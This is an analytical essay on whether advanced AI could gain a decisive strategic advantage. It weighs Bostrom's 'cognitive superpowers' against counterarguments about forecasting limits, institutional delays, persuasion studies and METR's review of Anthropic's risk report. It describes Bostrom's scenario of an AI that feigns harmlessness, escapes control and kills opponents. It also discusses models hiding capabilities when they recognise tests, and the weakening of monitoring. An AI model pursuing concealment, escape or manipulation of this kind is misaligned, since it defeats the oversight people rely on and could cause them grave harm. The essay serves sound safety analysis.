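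Cotra and Mowshowitz both note that a naive extrapolation leads to extremely capable AI within about a year. Forecasters have recently been too cautious on this subject. For example, Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But the extrapolation assumes that a doubling over one year will compound, and one year of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether progress will keep accelerating or has moved once to a faster, steady rate.

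Even the steady rate would matter for the profit agent. Its owner could switch every copy to a better model the day it was released, without hiring or training anyone. The new model would have the same permissions as the old one, but it might find uses for them that the owner had not considered when granting them.

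## Unpredictability, delay and opposition

A better model can make every copy of the profit agent more skilful overnight, but it can't make the energy committee meet sooner or reveal who will win the next election. Rival firms will also have better models by then. People who agree that AI will far exceed human ability still disagree about how much these obstacles would limit the power it gains.

### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

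Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names six "cognitive superpowers", the skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists them with their uses.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
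| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on its plans |

These skills count as superpowers only if they substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that can outwit any single security expert doesn't have the hacking superpower if the world's experts, with all their software, can still keep it out.

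Having one superpower could help an AI gain the others. An AI that excelled at AI research could give itself social skills, and one that earned a lot of money could buy computers and hire people. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that gets better at improving itself until it contributes more to its own progress than they do. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be harmless and escapes human control if it needs to. Once it is strong enough, it acts openly, and may begin by killing people who could oppose it.

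The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that the small increase in brain size separating humans from other apes had an enormous effect, but much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Davis asked whether a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants are far more intelligent than mice, but they don't control what mice do. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that power grows in proportion to intelligence. It fits AI less well than animals, though, because an AI trained on human writing starts with knowledge that took people thousands of years to collect.

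### How large a lead would have to be

Bostrom thinks the superpowers matter because together they could give one agent a decisive strategic advantage, and with it control of the world. An agent could gain this advantage by outproducing everyone else. The discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) considers an estimate that, to do this, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output, about $10 trillion a year when the world was producing nearly $80 trillion.

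Another participant suggested that an agent could need much less if it took over something crucial, such as the armed forces of the largest countries, or stole wealth faster than others could create it. Christiano answered that theft works only for an agent that is better at it than the rest of the world. A government would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal without serious consequences.

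Christiano considered a decisive advantage much more plausible if capabilities jumped and surprised the world. For example, if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the economy, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them by value. In a slower transition, investors and governments would notice and compete for the same resources, and the rest of the world would have time to build its own AI systems.

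Participants also argued about historical precedents. Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, but they had help from epidemics and many local allies. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could use allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans and ending up in charge of the winner. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945, and one participant thought it could have used them to dominate the world. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. Both examples suggest that a side with better technology can win far more than expected from its size, but that the result also depends on how the other side is organized.

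The newsletter series *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes more practical questions about any route to such an advantage, including which materials it needs, how long someone would have to control the AI, and how others could counter it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, biological weapons need a laboratory, and cyberweapons need only a computer. People therefore have more chances to notice and stop a nuclear programme than a hacking campaign.

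### Barak and Edelman's reply

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI may one day far outperform people in many fields and, for the sake of argument, that some AI systems may carry out strategies lasting years. But they doubt that these systems would have an overwhelming advantage.

Their argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A goal is short-term if people can judge the work, such as a piece of software or a bridge design, on its own merits. Devising a ten-year strategy for a company is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

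Predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, especially when the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict. At some point, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence therefore has diminishing returns for long-term strategy, and AI should have its greatest advantage in work such as engineering, where better analysis still improves the result.

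People will also have AI engineers, so a long-term AI that wanted to take control would have to defeat people aided by powerful short-term AI systems. Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both firms design excellent products, so the all-AI firm wins decisively only if its chief executive is much better at strategy. If unpredictable events soon disrupt strategic plans, that advantage will be small.

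The human chief executive can also ask an AI adviser to explain its suggestions in measurable terms. If the adviser recommended selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the company could check whether its share rose. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that pays off only after many steps, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen for reasons no person can follow. The company's board would have to trust it blindly for years, which Barak and Edelman think is unlikely.

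They apply the same reasoning to Bostrom's superpowers. Hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the skills of engineers, scientists and middle managers, so an AI could excel at them without leading anything. If progress depends mostly on computing power, an AI can't improve itself without limit just by rewriting its code. They are sceptical about social manipulation, because being much cleverer than a dog doesn't make it easy to persuade the dog to give up a bone. This example is weak, because a person can persuade the dog by offering it better food in exchange.

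One commenter on the essay objected that an AI needs only one brilliant strategy that works, so showing that most would fail isn't enough. Another noted that scientists often pursue goals for decades, while many companies plan mainly for the next quarter. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. If good engineering and science often require long-term plans, the AI systems that people use for them may not remain limited to short-term planning.

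Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. If a reward comes only at the end, and any step might lead to a dead end, almost no attempt at a long strategy will earn the reward, so the AI has little to learn from. An AI system also can't replay an election the way it can replay a chess position. The essay dates from 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. The method now works well in coding and mathematics, where agents can also retry easily, so this part of the argument applies mainly to politics, business and other settings that nobody can reset.

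### The intelligence of chief executives and doctors

Barak and Edelman cite the test scores of Swedish men entering the army as evidence that long-term leadership depends less on raw intelligence. The average score is about 5, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
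| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher than the chief executives of large companies but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. The scale stops at 9, so it couldn't show an average that high, but the chief executives' averages are well below 9.

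The scores partly reflect how people enter each profession. Medical schools select students by exam results, while a company may promote someone who is only fairly clever but knows the business and gets on with the staff. Selecting for several qualities at once lowers the average of each, even if more of each always helps.

For example, suppose that companies choose the most suitable 0.1% of candidates as executives, and that intelligence has a correlation of only 0.25 with suitability. The chosen executives would average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for executives of large Swedish companies. If the same relationship held far outside the human range, an AI that was average in every other respect could match these executives' suitability by being about 13.5 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. Barak and Edelman would reply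 that the relationship flattens long before that point. Data about people can't settle this, because nobody is that intelligent.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

Weather forecasting shows how chaos can limit even a very capable predictor. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. If errors double every two days, then

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t ÷ 2)

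Suppose a forecast starts with a storm's position wrong by 10 km, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 320 km. That takes five doublings, or ten days. Measuring the initial position ten times as accurately extends the forecast by 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6 days. A further tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days.

| Improvement in the initial measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
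|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1 |
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 100 times | 13.3 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 39.9 |

Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate, with errors far smaller than an atom, and no agent could measure that accurately, however intelligent it was.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). If errors doubled every two days, gaining that extra day would be equivalent to reducing the initial error by a factor of 1.4. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) reports that the model also predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official five-day forecasts.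 Under the same assumption, a 30% improvement would also be equivalent to gaining about a day.

An extra day of warning is very valuable to a town that has to evacuate, but it doesn't help anyone plan for a particular storm next year. The model's success also shows that forecasters hadn't reached the limit of what they could predict from the observations they had. Chaos guarantees a limit, but slow improvement in forecasts alone doesn't show that forecasters have reached it.

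Many long-range predictions don't require such detail. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, which is enough to plan the sale of heaters. Some quantities, such as technology and wealth, have also kept growing for centuries instead of fluctuating around an average. Nobody has measured how quickly prediction errors double in politics, so political events may become unpredictable faster or slower than the weather does.

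### Plans that don't need long predictions

An agent can pursue a distant goal without detailed forecasts by correcting errors as they appear, much as a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees all winter without a weather forecast. The profit agent doesn't need to know who will win an election in two years if it can build good relations with both parties and design a battery that would pass a safety test under either party. If it reacts faster than its opponents, unexpected events might even help it. The approach fails when a mistake is irreversible, or when the agent learns about it too late.

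Many small advantages can also add up to a large one without long-range prediction. An agent with a 52% chance of winning each even-odds bet has about a 90% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent bets, and is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000. If an agent's resources grow 2% a month faster than its rivals', the ratio of its resources to theirs will grow by a factor of nearly 11 in ten years. Barak and Edelman's argument is compatible with such advantages, because they expect AI to be strongest at short-term work.

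They would answer that people can use short-term AI to gain the same advantages. A bank with good AI defences can stop an AI hacker, however ambitious the hacker's goals are. They suggested that AI could help people prove that software is secure. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Attackers can still get around verified software by tricking an employee or exploiting something the proof doesn't cover, but AI has helped defenders as well as attackers.

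The disagreement then depends heavily on who has the best short-term AI. People start with most of the world's money, factories and weapons, so they can win if both sides have similar systems. If the long-term AI is several years ahead in hacking or weapons research, people's AI advisers may not help them much, even if neither side can predict events beyond the next month. People also need advisers they can trust. If the AI systems that are supposed to monitor a hostile AI share its goals or make the same mistakes, people have fewer defenders than they think.

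An AI may also gain power without defeating anyone, if people gradually hand control to it. A firm with a human chief executive could end up differing from one run by an AI only in who signs the contracts. Companies could also gradually give their AI systems longer-term goals. An engineer who judges code by whether it passes today's tests may get worse results than one who judges it by how well it works over a year, so competition rewards firms that train AI systems for long-term results. Neither process requires an AI to plan far ahead, and neither has an obvious moment when people would organize to resist.

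### Waiting for experiments and institutions

Even correct ideas can take a long time to change anything. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. He compares this to an air force, which gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes.

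Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" gives several reasons why intelligence may not help much. Cells and machines can only run so fast, some questions need data that nobody has collected, and some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits restrict what people will allow, and physical laws make some things impossible. Amodei still expects powerful AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments or better instruments for running them. He estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a tenfold acceleration. He considers a hundredfold acceleration much less likely, because experiments take time and often depend on the results of earlier ones.

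Suppose the profit agent needs ten months to develop a new battery, two for design and eight for testing. Designing 100 times as fast cuts the total only to just over eight months. If the agent also chooses its tests so well that it needs half as many, the total drops to about four months. Amdahl's law sets the limit in both cases, but in the second case the agent has reduced the amount of testing it has to wait for.

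A survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain suggests that testing is already delaying some of them. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues report that AI saved these scientists an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

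Research can speed up even while the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight, and with AI it thinks of twenty and tests ten. Its backlog now grows five times as fast, but it also runs 25% more tests. If the laboratory can tell which hypotheses are promising, it can also choose better ones to test. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions and doesn't measure discoveries, so it is better evidence of where the delays are than of how much AI has accelerated science.

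Institutions cause delays that better experiments can't remove. The profit agent could answer every objection to its fire-safety bill in a second and still wait months for a vote. People sometimes shorten such delays in emergencies, or when a competitor threatens to overtake them. People can also lengthen delays on purpose, and legislators who are frightened by an agent may pass a law against it first.

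### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) defines as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI may be capable of running a power station, but it has the power to do so only if someone connects it to the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend focusing on preventing AI systems from turning capability into power, for example by limiting their access and auditing what they do.

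They also argue that human power comes mostly from accumulated technology rather than cleverer brains. Barak and Edelman make a similar point about Newton, who wasn't necessarily cleverer than Archimedes but could build on 1,900 more years of discoveries. On this view, AI adds to what people can do, and the people who control it become more powerful as it does.

The distinction between capability and power is useful, but the gap between them protects people only while they control what an agent can access. Someone who gives an agent a browser, a budget and permission to act has already turned some of its capability into power. A capable enough agent might gain the rest itself by hacking into the power station or persuading an operator to let it in. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will ever have such an overwhelming advantage. They expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, in which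 computers far surpass people. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because trained people are already close to the best possible performance at both.

### Whether AI has reached a ceiling on forecasting

Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, then

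expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part is irreducible, because it stays the same however good the forecaster is. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an expected score of 0.21, while someone who says 60% gets 0.22, so even unlimited intelligence could improve the second forecaster's expected score by only 0.01.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with people on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions about future events. In October 2025, it reported that superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Based on the rate of improvement, it projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

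Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI wouldn't forecast much better than superforecasters, so matching superforecasters wouldn't refute them. But models improved steadily, with no sign that they had reached a limit by 2025. We can't tell from the scores how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 is error that no forecaster could avoid, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind real questions.

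Forecasts about AI suggest that better knowledge can sometimes reduce people's errors. Todd's review of 18 months of such forecasts, published in October 2026, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. The review is weaker evidence about forecasting in general, because many of the errors came from underestimating the same thing, the speed of AI progress.

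AI can also be useful for forecasting without being more accurate than the best people. It could make a million forecasts a day at little cost, while a team of superforecasters might spend an afternoon on one. For the profit agent, decent forecasts of demand in every town would probably be worth more than an excellent forecast of one election.

### Whether AI has reached a ceiling on persuasion

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had people take a quiz for money while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude about 68% of the time and the human persuaders about 60%. They earned less when Claude argued for wrong answers.

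This result counts against a strict reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since people acted against their own interests, even though, like most victims of fraud, they didn't know it. However, the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not professional salespeople or con artists, and the sums were small. Persuading someone to give up a £1 bonus is much easier than persuading an operator to sabotage a power station.

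*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on what makes AI persuasive, in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Further training for persuasiveness increased the effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and instructions about how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, but they also made more false ones.

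Special training produced large gains in persuasion, so ordinary models hadn't reached a limit. Scale helped less, in what looks like the diminishing returns Narayanan and Kapoor would expect: a model trained with ten times as much computing power shifted opinions by only about 1.6 percentage points more. The participants were paid to have a conversation. In a real campaign, the profit agent would first have to get voters to talk to it, and its opponents' agents would be talking to them too.

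Small effects can still matter when an agent reaches many people. If an agent spoke to a million voters and changed the votes of 1% of them, it would shift 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Bostrom's social manipulation superpower would require far more, because the AI would have to out-persuade the rest of civilization. The experiments show that AI can be somewhat more persuasive than typical people in a short conversation. They don't support the claim that AI persuasion is capped at the human level, or that it is close to a superpower.

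### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies now have to judge whether their models are capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment (having goals that conflict with what people want) is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from misalignment. If a model did have hidden harmful goals in every setting, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. A blog post by a security specialist, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

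In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

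The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. It agreed because other evidence showed that the model couldn't do such research in key areas, and it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report.

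A model's limited capabilities can be a sound reason to think it is safe. A model that can't hack a bank can't steal money that way, whatever its goals are. But this reason weakens as models improve, even if nothing else gets worse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 20% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it, and a one in 1,000 chance that it is capable of causing a catastrophe. If these chances are independent, and a model that meets all three conditions always causes a catastrophe, the risk is one in 100,000. If later models are certain to be capable enough, and the other two chances stay the same, the risk rises to one in 100.

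To keep the risk at its earlier level, Anthropic would have to make dangerous goals or safeguard failures 1,000 times less likely, or restrict the model's access so it couldn't use its capabilities. It would also need much better evidence that these measures worked, since METR found the existing evidence inadequate even for the weaker models. Society's defences could make up part of the difference. More secure software, for example, raises the capability needed to cause a catastrophe.

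Developers could also fail to notice when a model's capabilities are no longer limited enough to rule out a catastrophe. Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure, and Anthropic's report says that dangerous capabilities might change suddenly with scale. It also says that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognizes a test could hide what it can do, so a low score would be weaker evidence that it is harmless. If developers can no longer show that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, METR's main reason for calling the risk low no longer applies. Before giving the model more access, developers would then need to show that it is aligned or that the safeguards would hold.
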